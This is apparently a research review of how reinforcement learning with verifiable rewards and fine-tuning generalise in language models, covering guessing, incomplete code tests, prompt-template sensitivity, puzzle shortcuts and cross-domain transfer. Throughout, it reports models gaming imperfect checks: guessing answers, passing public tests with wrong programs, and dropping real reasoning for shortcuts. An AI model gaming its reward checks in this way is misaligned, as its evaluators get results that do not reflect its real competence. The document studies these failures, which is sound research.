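A check of the final answer cannot distinguish a sound solution from a lucky guess. Suppose a model can work out a multiple-choice question with four options 10% of the time and otherwise picks an option at random. Its success rate is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 32.5%, and over two thirds of its correct responses are guesses. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that GRPO gives these guesses the same weight as real solutions. GRPO gives correct responses the most weight when they are rare.

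The problem extends beyond multiple choice. In the training portion of MATH, 56% of the answers belong to types with a limited number of possible values, such as whole numbers from −10 to 10. Even so, always answering "2" would be right only 2.7% of the time. Choosing at random among the ten most common answers would score about 2%. The paper gives a score of 20.6% for this strategy, which cannot be right because none of the ten answers is correct more often than "2". That figure is the share of questions that have one of the ten answers.

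Reinforcement learning makes a habit such as guessing more common across questions only if the habit succeeds more often than the model's average response. A guess of "2" that happens to be right gets a large positive advantage on that question, but the same guess is wrong on nearly all the others. Guessing is therefore a serious risk on four-option questions that the model solves less than a quarter of the time, and a much smaller risk on most MATH questions.

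Wang, Basu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on MATH and found that GRPO raised its MATH-500 score by 7.2 points but changed its scores on three multiple-choice mathematics tests by only −0.2, 2.3 and 5.3 points. Their alternative, *SignBalance*, gives every correct response the same weight, however rare success is. It scored 71.9% on one of these tests, SAT-Math, against 65.6% for GRPO, but 53.6% on MATH-500, against 56.6% for GRPO. The SAT-Math scores are all multiples of 1/64, so the difference on that test is probably only four questions.

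The cause is also unclear. In an example from the paper, the GRPO model correctly calculated that the largest proper factor of 54,321 is 18,107, but then chose the letter for 121. This error could come from a habit of guessing letters, or from a lack of practice at matching answers to letters, since MATH has few multiple-choice questions.

On harder problems, RLVR can make a model's answers depend more on its written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured how much a model's answer depended on its reasoning and whether the reasoning was enough to support the answer. Training on the hardest level of MATH raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, the dependence score from 0.23 to 0.51 and the support score from 0.23 to 0.42. Widespread guessing should have lowered both scores. They did fall in some of the paper's other experiments, so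 higher accuracy does not guarantee better reasoning.

### Incomplete tests of programs

In programming, the check runs the model's code on a set of tests. A program that fails a valid test is wrong, but one that passes every test may still fail on cases the tests do not cover. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how often this happens with the public tests of three coding benchmarks. Of the programs by Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B that passed these tests, 20–21% were wrong on CodeContests, 24–26% on LiveCodeBench and 65–67% on TACO.

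The tests caught 82–91% of the wrong programs, so they were not especially weak. The problem on TACO is that correct programs are rare. The figures for Qwen3-4B imply that only about 6% of its programs were correct. Of 1,000 programs, the 60 correct ones would pass, along with about 114 of the 940 wrong ones (12%). GRPO would therefore reward nearly two wrong programs for every correct one.

Rewarding programs for passing the public tests can teach the model shortcuts that satisfy those tests and fail elsewhere. Xu and colleagues therefore proposed *NOPO*, which penalises failing programs but never directly rewards passing ones. On CodeContests, GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's pass@16 from 41.2% to 43.8%, and NOPO raised it to 50.5%. NOPO also gave larger gains than GRPO on TACO and LiveCodeBench, and it kept its advantage when the team trained on CodeContests and tested on other coding benchmarks.

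GRPO thus improved real performance despite the incomplete tests. The comparison does not establish that false passes caused its smaller gains, because only penalising failures also tends to keep responses varied, which especially raises pass@16. Running GRPO with complete tests would separate the two causes.

### Prompt wording

The prompt can affect scores after training as well as before it. In *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models that answer questions about images, then changed the prompt template without changing what the questions meant. The table averages their results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B over seven benchmarks of exam, medical and document questions.

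| Training | Original template | Changed template |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| GRPO with one template | 52.2% | 49.2% |
| GRPO with five templates | 51.5% | 50.4% |

A model trained with one template scored an average of 2.3 points higher than the untrained model, but 0.6 points lower when the template's wording changed. On MathVista, a test of mathematics with images, the change lowered the trained model's score from 70.1% to 65.7% and raised the untrained model's from 68.4% to 69.6%. Training with five templates removed most of this sensitivity, but the average gain under the changed template was only 0.5 points.

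Tang and colleagues explain why the reward allows this. If every training prompt asks for a boxed answer, a model that always writes a box earns the same reward as one that follows whatever format the prompt requests. The two models behave differently only when a prompt asks for another format. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from correct answers in the wrong format, which would be the reverse of the gain that Lyu measured.

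### Controls for a convincing test

Test questions have to be newer than the model's pretraining data to rule out leakage. New competition problems qualify, but there are few of them. AIME 2025 has 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. A program that generates questions can supply thousands, but a benchmark built from one generator covers a narrower range of mathematics.

Researchers can measure how much of the gain depends on rewarding correct answers by comparing the trained model with one rewarded only for answer format, using the same questions and number of updates. They should also test the untrained model with its best prompt, since a poor prompt can lower its score by more than 20 points. Rescoring the stored responses with a second marking program takes very little extra computation.

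Testing several model families guards against conclusions that depend on one family's pretraining. At least one family should be weak at the task, because a strong model may improve even with random rewards. Testing each question in several wordings, including some that ask for a different answer format, would show whether the improvement persists outside the training template.

None of the experiments above includes all of these controls. The SynLogic runs in *Mirage or Method?* come closest. Correct rewards raised the scores of both Qwen and Llama, the format-only reward raised neither, and the team found no sign of leakage in its logic tests. However, the team did not vary the wording of the puzzles.

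## Experiments on generated tasks: new instances, new rules and other task types

With generated questions, researchers can rule out leakage and keep the difficulty roughly constant while they change a question's details, then one of its rules, then the whole task.

### New instances: schedules and rising sequences

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, chose two puzzles that a standard algorithm solves, and kept only questions with a single best solution. In *activity scheduling*, the model sees a numbered list of activities with their start and end times and has to pick as many as possible without any overlap. The standard method sorts the activities by end time and then goes down the list, taking every activity that does not overlap with the last one taken. For an example with five activities from the paper, it works like this:

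| Activity, sorted by end time | Time | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 04:48 to 06:14 | Take |
| 1 | 06:09 to 07:24 | Skip, overlaps with 5 |
| 2 | 07:13 to 08:23 | Take |
| 3 | 07:29 to 09:28 | Skip, overlaps with 2 |
| 4 | 08:24 to 10:18 | Take |

The answer is three activities: 5, 2 and 4.

In the *longest increasing subsequence* (LIS) puzzle, the model receives a column of numbers and must find the longest set of rows whose values rise from top to bottom. For 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606, the answer is rows 3, 4 and 5.

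The model must state both the rows and how many there are, so a reward can check either. Alam and Rastogi used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately with each of these rewards:

- *Count*: 1 if the number of rows is right.
- *Count and format* (LIS only): 0.9 for the right number and 0.1 for showing reasoning and using the required format.
- *Exact rows*: 1 if the whole list of rows is right.
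- *Partial rows*: the share of the correct list that the response gets right before its first mistake, minus 0.1 if the list has the wrong length. If the correct list is 5, 2, 4, then 5, 2, 3 earns 0.67 and 5, 2 earns 0.57.
- *Sorting* (scheduling only): 1 if the response lists all the activities in order of end time.

The tables in the questions had between 5 and 16 rows, and half of the questions included a hint that named the method. No test table had the same number of rows as a training table, so the test questions were not purely new instances. The results table shows how often the most common answer among 256 responses was right on the 462 scheduling questions in the test.

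| Reward in training | Correct count | Correct list of rows |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 24% | 0.4% |
| Count | 68% | 34% |
| Exact rows | 74% | 72% |
| Partial rows | 75% | 71% |

Training improved success on unseen schedules. Even the count reward, which ignores the rows, raised the share of correct lists from almost zero to a third.

On LIS, the count reward improved the counts, but the lists of rows remained poor. Within a few updates the model stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only a short answer. With the format bonus it kept writing, and nearly every response contained Python code, but the model did not work through the code to get its answer. Rewarding the rows helped more, raising the share of correct lists from about 8% to 42% with the exact reward and 40% with the partial one.

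### Evidence of shortcuts

Alam and Rastogi conclude that training often strengthened superficial shortcuts. For LIS, they tried to predict a model's count from simple features of the table, such as the number of rows and how often a value is higher than the one before. The predictions explained 74–87% of the variation in the trained models' answers and none in the untrained model's.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the features include close approximations to the right answer, such as the length that a search with only two or three candidates would find. A model that solved every question properly would therefore also be easy to predict. A test of how well the same features predict the correct counts was needed for comparison. The mismatch between good counts and poor lists is stronger evidence, since a model that had found the sequence could also list its rows.

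In scheduling, the suspicion is based on the sorting step. Models trained to give the right rows often began with a "sorted" list, but only about 2% of their responses sorted all the activities correctly. However, the puzzle can be solved without a perfect sort. In the example above, swapping activities 1 and 2 in the sorted list still leads to 5, 2, 4. The longest correctly ordered stretch also grew from 25% of the list in the untrained model to 52% after training with the exact-rows reward. The models evidently did not follow the standard method exactly, but they may have followed a looser version of it.

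Rewarding only the sorting step led the model to submit the entire sorted list as its schedule, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. When Alam and Rastogi switched to the count reward after 10 updates, the model recovered. When they switched after 30, it did not improve even on the training questions, perhaps because GRPO had hardly any correct responses left to reinforce.

### Why a shortcut can pass a held-out test

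A shortcut that correctly answers 60% of the questions from a generator will also correctly answer about 60% of new questions from that generator. The generalisation gap, which is the difference between success on training and held-out questions, will therefore be close to zero.

For example, the values in a five-row LIS table without ties can appear in 120 orders, and 44 of these have a single longest rising sequence. Its length is 2 in four cases, 3 in 27, 4 in 12 and 5 in one. A model that always answers "3" is therefore right in 27 of the 44 cases (61%) without looking at the values, and it does just as well on new five-row tables. Checking which rows the model names removes most of the benefit of guessing, because there are ten ways to choose three rows out of five.

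The shortcut can also displace a sound method. If the model works through five-row tables but makes enough mistakes to be right only 40% of the time, answering "3" at once earns more reward, so GRPO strengthens the shortcut instead. This may be why the reasoning disappeared under the count reward.

By the definition used here, such a model has generalised to new instances, because its success on them rose. But what it learned is useless as soon as someone asks for the rows or changes the range of tables. One way to find out what a model has learned is to design tasks in which the response reveals the model's strategy, as *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) does with string functions that the model has to invert. Another way is to change a rule.

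### New rules: a card game and a walk through the city

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the 24 game with playing cards. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and every hand included at least one of them. The prompt stated the rule each time. For example, an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king make 24 under the old rule with 10 × 3 − 6 × 1. Under the new rule that expression equals 33, and one correct answer is (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3.

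The team also trained a model to follow walking directions through a city. In training it turned by compass direction, such as "northeast", and in the test it had to use "left" or "slightly right". The card and navigation tasks each had a text version and an image version. The table shows the success rate for cards and the share of correct steps for navigation, both under the new rules.

| Task | Starting model | After RL | After SFT |
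|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Reinforcement learning (RL) improved all four results and SFT lowered all four. In the card game, though, RL's improvement under a new rule was only about three points. The gain was much larger when the rule stayed the same and only the colour of the suits changed: RL raised success in the image version by 17.6 points, from 23.6% to 41.2%.

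The setup also differs from ordinary RLVR. Training used PPO with rewards ranging from 5 for a correct equation down to −3 for an illegal one. In the card game, the model had up to five tries at each hand, with feedback after each failure, and one correct try counted as success. In separate text-only runs with the same amount of computation, the gain under the new rule for card values was 5.99 points with ten tries but only 0.48 with one, the number used in most RLVR. RL's advantage over SFT in this game is mainly that it avoided the damage SFT did.

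The starting model had already been through some SFT. Without it, the model rambled and RL failed. RL also could not restore performance under the new navigation rule once too much SFT had made the model overfit to the old one.

### When supervised fine-tuning generalises too

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) suggests that the failure arose because all the SFT prompts in the card game stated the same card values, so a model could fit the training data perfectly without reading the values. It found that, in that game and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, varying the instructions during SFT greatly improved success under unseen rules and hardly affected success under the familiar ones.

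The explanation is incomplete, since the RL prompts in the card game also stated only one rule. RL reinforces responses that the model already writes, so it may disturb the model's existing tendency to read the rule less than imitation does. However, RL does not guarantee that this tendency survives. In the image-question experiments by Tang and colleagues, GRPO with a single prompt template also made a model more sensitive to changes in wording.

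The example solutions in the card game gave an equation but no reasoning. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, instead used long written solutions that included false starts and checks. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, mathematics had improved a great deal, but programming and science had gained little and instruction following had become worse. After eight passes, all four were above their starting levels. Researchers who stopped training early would have concluded that SFT does not generalise.

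Ren and colleagues also used solutions to Countdown, the relative of the 24 game with a varying target:

| Training data for Qwen3-14B-Base | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| Long solutions to Countdown | 91.5% | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |
| Short solutions to mathematics problems | 82.4% | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Long solutions to mathematics problems | 95.1% | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |

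Training on long solutions to a simple number game helped more with competition mathematics than training on short solutions to mathematics problems. Habits such as backtracking and checking may therefore carry over independently of the subject. The effect was smaller in an eight-billion-parameter model. Weaker models trained on long mathematics solutions mostly copied their length and gained little. Low-quality solutions lowered scores on most tests. Ren and colleagues conclude that generalisation from SFT depends on the length of training, the data and the model. They did not train any models with RL, so the paper does not show that SFT and RL generalise equally well.

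Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared RL with SFT by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and testing it on twelve other reasoning tasks. RL raised the average on those tasks from 33.8% to 43.8%, and SFT with one correct solution per problem did less well. But RL had used eight responses per problem. When SFT used as many, including about 98,000 incorrect ones, it generalised as well as RL, and with a suitable mixture of sources it did better.

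In the best mixture, 90% of the responses came from the model that had already been through RL, so the method still depends on RL. Answer format also distorts some of the scores. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the RL model scored 45.7% and one of the SFT models scored 1.1%. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the SFT model must usually have failed to give its answer in a form the scoring program could read.

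### New constraints on a piece of writing

Ordinary requests can also contain checkable constraints, such as "answer in at most five sentences". The benchmark IFEval tests 25 types of these. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) added IFBench, which tests 58 new types, including writing every Nth word in French and keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They trained models on the 25 IFEval types and 29 others found in neither benchmark. For these models, IFEval tests familiar constraints in new prompts, while IFBench tests new constraints.

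| Model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (before its own RLVR stage) | 81.1% | 92.2% | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7% | 89.1% | 31.3% | 45.9% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7% | 74.5% | 16.7% | 44.6% |

The gain under new rules is much larger here than in the card game, and it appears in three model families. The Tulu model gained more on new constraints (19.1 points) than on familiar ones (11.1), but its starting scores on the two differed. Training removed 59% of its failures on familiar constraints and 26% of those on new ones.

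The variety of the training constraints probably explains part of the difference from the card game. A model trained on one set of card values can ignore the rule, which is not possible when training combines 54 types of constraint in changing ways. Pyatkin and colleagues found that training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though the test prompts contained no more than three. They also varied the numbers in the constraints. When the test limits were 1 to 20 sentences, for example, models trained on limits of 20 to 40 scored lower than models trained on the tested range. Training on a wider range that included the tested one worked at least as well as training on the tested range alone.

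In another experiment they left out whole categories of constraint from training. Leaving out length or keyword constraints reduced IFEval scores the most, while leaving out upper- and lower-case rules or format rules made almost no difference. But the model was already good at case and format (83% and 94%, compared with 69% for length), so this doesn't quite show that it learned those skills from other categories. *VerIF* (2025) trained on only five types of constraint and found improvements on most types in IFEval, with larger ones for the types in the training data.

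Part of what transfers may be a general tendency to put the constraint ahead of the rest of the request. When asked to solve a profit problem and include certain keywords, one trained model just repeated the keywords over and over. The Tulu model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general response quality, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. When Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward for overall quality, the AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6%, but the IFBench score reached only 30%. That run was shorter and sampled fewer responses per prompt, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Still, some of the 19-point gain may have come from neglecting the rest of the request.

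### Other task types

In *Reasoning Gym*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) provide over 100 task generators in categories such as algebra and games. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several tasks from a category and tested it on another task in that category. The test task has its own generator, so it differs more from the training tasks than a new rule would.

| Category | Before training | After training on related tasks |
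|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 5.0% | 16.7% |
| Algorithms | 52.3% | 59.7% |
| Arithmetic | 89.7% | 96.0% |
| Cognition | 40.3% | 42.3% |
| Games | 0.0% | 3.3% |

All five scores rose, but each test had only 50 problems, so the last two gains are too small to rely on. Transfer to other categories ranged from slightly negative to very large. Training on algorithms raised the algebra score from 23.8% to 52.9% and the geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%, while training on logic lowered the games score from 8.4% to 7.6%. The starting score of 0.8% in geometry suggests that the model had trouble presenting its answers, and the training included a bonus for format. Without a run that rewarded only format, we cannot tell how much of the gain came from better reasoning.

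In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 questions from one of four fields and tested it on all four. In the logic questions, some people on an island always tell the truth and others always lie, and the solver has to work out who is who. The puzzles come from 36 generators.

| Trained on | MATH-500 | Science (GPQA) | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
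| First step of training | 36–42% | 8–11% | 20–22% | 2–3% |
| Mathematics | 66.3% | 19.6% | 30.3% | 5.9% |
| Science | 62.6% | 36.9% | 25.9% | 3.9% |
| Logic | 60.6% | 21.5% | 97.7% | 6.2% |
| Puzzles | 58.4% | 29.2% | 32.9% | 29.0% |

The model learned to solve logic questions reliably only when it was trained on them. This agrees with the single-puzzle runs by Wu, Wang and colleagues. On MATH-500, however, the training field made little difference to its performance.

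Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 released models with the models they started from, on 16 benchmarks. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.9 points (median about 1.7) in the fields each model had trained on, and fell by an average of 3.2 points (median about 2.5) in other fields. Within the training field, changes ranged from −26 to +30 points, and eight of the 18 models became worse.

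Some of the scores again reflect format more than knowledge. A model trained on finance fell from 3.3% to 1.3% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions answered yes, no or maybe. Guessing would score far higher than either figure, so the fall does not measure a change in medical reasoning.

To isolate the effect of the training field, Hu and colleagues trained three models from the same 1.5-billion-parameter starting point, each on 40,000 questions from a single field. Training on mathematics improved accuracy in mathematics and programming but reduced it on a group of medical, legal, financial and fact-checking tests. Overall, accuracy rose by 3.1 points in mathematics and fell by 1.8 points across everything else. When the starting model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, accuracy outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points, a small but statistically significant gain, so training on mathematics does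 not always reduce accuracy in other fields.

The model trained on knowledge questions became worse at the tests in its own field. This study groups medicine, law and finance under one label, but they probably don't form a task family. Tasks with different labels can also have a lot in common, as the transfer between mathematics and programming suggests. Most of the cross-domain bounds that Zhu and colleagues calculated exceeded the base model's accuracy, which is also consistent with this.

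### How to read a transfer table

A table of training fields against test fields shows the net effect of training on one set of questions on average success in another, and roughly how specific the improvement is. Yang, Wang and colleagues found that training on the three other fields produced, on average, 82% of the gain on MATH-500 that training on mathematics did. The figure was 50% for science, 12% for puzzles and 11% for logic. Most of the improvement in mathematics therefore did not require mathematics questions, unlike most of the improvement in logic, which required logic questions.

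The table doesn't show what the fields share. It could be a method of reasoning, a habit of checking, or just a readable final answer. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, but the model scored about 10% before training on mathematics and only 19.6% after. It could have gained that much just by learning to state an answer every time.

Scores also depend on the test conditions. In a separate evaluation in the same paper, the model trained on mathematics scored 82.8% on mathematics instead of 66.3%, and the one trained on logic scored 88.1% on logic instead of 97.7%. The 16.5-point difference between the two mathematics scores is twice the gap between the best and worst training fields for MATH-500. The finding about logic still holds, because that gap is about 65 points for logic.

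A one-way or uneven effect doesn't by itself show that one skill contains another. Hu and colleagues suggest that knowledge questions involve a broader kind of reasoning that includes mathematical reasoning, because training on them helped with mathematics but not the other way round. However, the sign rule is symmetric when the model's parameters are the same. The totals in a table can still differ greatly, because the tests leave different amounts of room for improvement and the models' parameters diverge during training. For example, logic training added 24 points in mathematics, while mathematics training added 9 in logic.

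Two fields may also still be compatible despite a poor result in one cell. When Yang, Wang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. When they mixed mathematics, science and logic questions throughout training, the model scored 40.0% on science and 95.4% on logic, both higher than models trained on one field alone scored in the same evaluation. As in the experiments with one problem at a time, it mattered whether the model was still practising the skill in its current batches.

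## Experiments where the unseen questions are harder or longer than the training questions

A model can solve new questions at the difficulty it trained on and still fail when the questions get harder. If its success rate falls by more than the extra steps would explain, the model may be applying the right method badly, it may have stopped using that method, or the harder questions may need a method that the training never covered.

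### Larger versions of familiar problems

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, wrote 40 generators of mathematics problems with graded levels of difficulty. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 problems from levels 1 and 2, then tested it on level 3. On Zebra puzzles, the model's success rate was about 30% before this training, and it rose by 61 percentage points at the trained levels and 53 at level 3. In geometry, it rose by 31 points at the trained levels but only 8 at level 3.

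For the greatest common divisor of two large numbers, the same training raised success at level 3 only from 6% to 10%. Training on levels 1 to 4 left success at level 5 unchanged at 3%. Higher levels have larger answers, which require longer calculations, so arithmetic slips could explain much of this failure.

Sun, Hu and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1's incorrect responses to questions about the rank of a matrix, which a solver can find by a fixed procedure. From difficulty level 1 to level 7, the share of the text devoted to calculation fell from about 65% to below 40%, and the share devoted to guessing the answer rose. The remaining calculations were more accurate at the higher levels. R1 evidently skipped much of the work on large matrices, although this analysis covers only incorrect responses.

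How well a model generalises depends on the structure of the solution as well as its length. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained models on Countdown. The models could then handle problems with more numbers than in training, and expressions with structures they had not seen. They learned balanced expressions, which split the work evenly between two parts, before deeply nested ones. They stayed weak on expressions with most of the nesting on the right, such as 5 × (5 − 1 ÷ 5). Perhaps these are hard because the model has to write the 5 and the multiplication sign before it has worked out what goes in the brackets.

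### Working backwards from an output

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, by Pang and Wang, uses a task that makes the model's method easy to see. Each question gives the Python code of a function f and an output y, and the model must find several different inputs x with f(x) = y. All inputs and outputs are strings of digits.

Suppose f replaces each digit with its distance from the next digit, comparing the last digit with the first, and y is 213. A solver can start by choosing 5 as the first digit. The second digit must differ from 5 by 2, so it is 3 or 7. The third digit must differ from 5 by 3, so it is 2 or 8. The second and third digits must differ by 1, which leaves 532 and 578. Pang and Wang call this method *derivation*. The alternative is *enumeration*, in which the solver guesses whole strings and checks them one by one.

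They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 50,000 questions about 18 functions and held out six others. The training questions had outputs of four to six digits and asked for two inputs. At this difficulty, the model scored about 91% on the held-out functions. These functions are built from much the same operations as the training ones, and Pang and Wang deliberately made them easier, so this was a fairly gentle test of new rules. The harder tests were:

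- *More answers*: each question asks for three to six inputs.
- *Longer outputs*: y has six to ten digits.
- *Both*: the two changes together.
- *Length change*: six new functions whose outputs are one digit longer or shorter than their inputs.

The model's score stayed above 80% when questions asked for more answers, but fell to 6% on the length-change test. The score is roughly the share of requested answers that the model gets right, so asking for more does not automatically lower it. Pang and Wang had a language model label the method used in each response, and its labels matched their own in 96 of 100 cases. The trained model used derivation in 85% of its responses at the familiar difficulty, but in fewer than half on each of the three hardest tests. In most failures, the model guessed repeatedly until the response reached its length limit. Pang and Wang call this *reasoning-strategy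 collapse*.

One question in the length-change test needs little calculation. The function adds the first and last digits, drops the last digit, and replaces each remaining number with its remainder after division by 5. The output is 424331344, and putting a zero at the end of it gives a correct input, 4243313440. Other functions in the test are harder to reverse. This question also has a nine-digit output and asks for three inputs, so the fall to 6% does not measure the effect of unequal lengths alone.

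### Adding functions with only one answer

All 18 training functions were many-to-one, so several inputs give the same output. Pang and Wang trained a second model on an equal mixture of these and one-to-one functions, such as reversing the string and adding 1 to each digit. One-to-one questions have a single answer, so they are less like the harder tests than the original training questions are. Both models scored 91–92% at the familiar difficulty but differed greatly on length change. The table gives averages over three runs.

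| Training functions | Score on length change | Responses using derivation |
|---|---|---|
| Many-to-one only | 5.3% | 48.3% |
| Half many-to-one, half one-to-one | 21.7% | 93.3% |

The mixture almost completely restored derivation, but the model still failed on most questions. Using derivation more often probably explains less than half of the gain. Even if all the first model's correct answers came from derivation, only about 11% of its derivations succeeded (5.3/48.3). At that rate, using derivation in 93% of responses would give a score of about 10%. The rest of the improvement must have come from carrying out the derivations better, unless the questions on which the first model guessed were unusually easy to answer by derivation.

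The model trained on three one-to-one questions for every many-to-one question used derivation even more often than the model trained on equal numbers, but scored lower. Pang and Wang examined 128 questions on which the models trained on different mixtures disagreed. The three-to-one model made errors in carrying out the method in 32.8% of its responses, compared with 24.2% for the equal-mixture model. It also had less practice at finding several answers, and gave too few in 11.7% of cases.

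When Pang and Wang added the same number of new many-to-one functions instead of one-to-one functions, results on the harder tests did not improve, so greater variety alone did not produce the earlier improvement. When they repeated the comparison with a different set of many-to-one functions, the one-to-one functions again helped.

All these results come from one base model. Pang and Wang left two others out of the main study. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could not do the basic task, reaching only 27.1% at the familiar difficulty after training, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct had too little to learn, reaching 97.8% within 20 updates. It is therefore still unknown how common strategy collapse is among models in general.

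### Information per step

Pang and Wang explain the benefit of one-to-one functions by how much each step narrows the search. If N strings are possible and M of them are correct, finding a correct one takes

D = log₂(N/M) bits of information.

In the example with output 213, 14 of the 1,000 three-digit strings are correct, so D is about 6.2 bits. For a one-to-one function, only one string is correct, so D is about 10 bits. A response with T steps, each supplying at most b bits, can succeed reliably only if Tb is at least D.

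Each step of a derivation rules out a large share of the remaining strings. Once the first digit is 5, 100 strings remain. The condition on the second digit reduces them to 20, the third to four, and the last condition to two. A wrong guess removes only one string, so guessing is much less useful when there is a single answer. Fifty different guesses find at least one correct input about 51% of the time if 14 of the 1,000 strings are correct, but only 5% of the time if one is.

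GRPO never sees these steps separately, so the theory has to show how a reward for the final answer can favour the better ones. Let p_t be the probability that the model will finish correctly, given everything it has written up to step t. At the end, this probability is 1 or 0, the same as the reward r. The changes along the way must therefore add up to the difference between the reward and the starting success rate:

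r − p₀ = (p₁ − p₀) + (p₂ − p₁) + … + (p_T − p_{T−1}).

Suppose a response has a 40% chance of success at the start, reaches 70% after a useful step, and ends correctly after a second step. Its chance of success rises by 30 percentage points with each step. GRPO gives both steps the same weight, but other responses containing the useful step also tend to succeed. Pang and Wang prove that with large groups of responses, the average update to each step is proportional to the change in success probability that it causes.

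This change depends on the model's skill as well as on the information in the step, so training can discourage a sound derivation step if the model usually makes a mistake later. The theory explains why training favours derivation on the training questions, but not why the model stops using it on harder ones.

Pang and Wang ran two further experiments that support the general idea. In one, they cut the length limit in training from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000, which leaves less room for guessing. In the other, they ruled out certain digits in each question, which reduces the number of correct strings. Both changes made derivation more common in the harder tests, but neither raised the score on length change as much as the equal mixture did.

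Pang and Wang also examined when each model settles on a method. For the model trained only on many-to-one functions, a simple classifier could predict the method from the model's internal state before the model had written any reasoning. For the model trained on the mixture, it could do so only after the response had begun to analyse the function. They suggest that the first model may choose a method without considering the problem. However, that model had already processed the whole question by then, and the classifier must have detected differences between individual questions, because it beat a baseline that accounted for the function and the test set.

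### Three levels of causal question

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, used questions about networks of causes and effects. Suppose half of all weeks are hot. In a hot week, ice-cream sales are high with probability 0.8 and the beach is crowded with probability 0.9. In a cool week, these probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3. The questions have three levels:

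- An *association* question asks what an observation implies. If sales are high, the week is hot with probability 0.8, so the beach is crowded with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.
- An *intervention* question asks what happens when someone sets a variable. If a shop raises sales by halving its prices, this reveals nothing about the weather, and the probability of a crowded beach is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.
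- A *counterfactual* question asks what would have happened in a case already observed. If the beach was not crowded, the week was cool with probability 0.875. Had that week been hot, the beach would have been crowded with probability 0.875 × 0.9 ≈ 0.79. In the remaining cases the week was hot anyway and the beach still was not crowded.

The real questions involve ten such variables and give all the probabilities. Association is usually harder than intervention here, because the solver has to reason backwards from the observation.

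Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Instruct models of three sizes on 8,000 questions from a single level and tested them on new networks. The RLVR models wrote out their reasoning, while those in the main SFT comparison were trained to give the answer immediately. The table shows results for models trained and tested on the same level.

| Model and level | Before training, with reasoning | After RLVR | After SFT |
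|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, intervention | 16.5% | 50.0% | 56.4% |
| 3B, association | 7.2% | 26.3% | 36.0% |
| 3B, counterfactual | 3.7% | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 7B, intervention | 51.0% | 90.4% | 58.2% |
| 7B, association | 18.6% | 57.4% | 40.4% |
| 7B, counterfactual | 7.3% | 13.6% | 15.3% |
| 32B, intervention | 89.4% | 97.4% | 69.8% |
| 32B, association | 58.7% | 78.0% | 48.0% |
| 32B, counterfactual | 11.0% | 16.4% | 18.1% |

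The comparison with SFT favours RLVR on questions that need long calculations, because the SFT models were trained on answers alone and could not write out calculations. Lu and colleagues also trained the 7B model by SFT on its own correct reasoning. This model scored 75.8% on intervention questions, roughly halfway between SFT on answers alone and RLVR. On the most complex intervention questions, it scored 21.6%, compared with 58.6% for RLVR.

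Training on one level also helped with others, especially when the training questions were harder than the test questions. After RLVR on association questions alone, the 7B model reached 87.5% on the easier intervention questions, a gain about 93% as large as that from training on intervention directly. After training on intervention, it reached 39.7% on association, a gain about 54% as large as that from direct training. The 32B model improved more on the harder level, where training on intervention gave about 80% of the gain from direct training.

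### Why initial competence matters

All the models initially tried to calculate answers by summing over the possible values of other variables. The 3B model rarely got these sums right, and after RLVR it mostly stopped attempting them. On association questions, the share of its responses without any such sum rose from 19% to 83%. Its success rate rose from 24% to 90% on the simplest intervention questions, in which at most two variables matter, but fell from 10.4% to 8.6% on the next hardest group. Because the proper method so often failed, the reward favoured a shortcut that works on easy questions.

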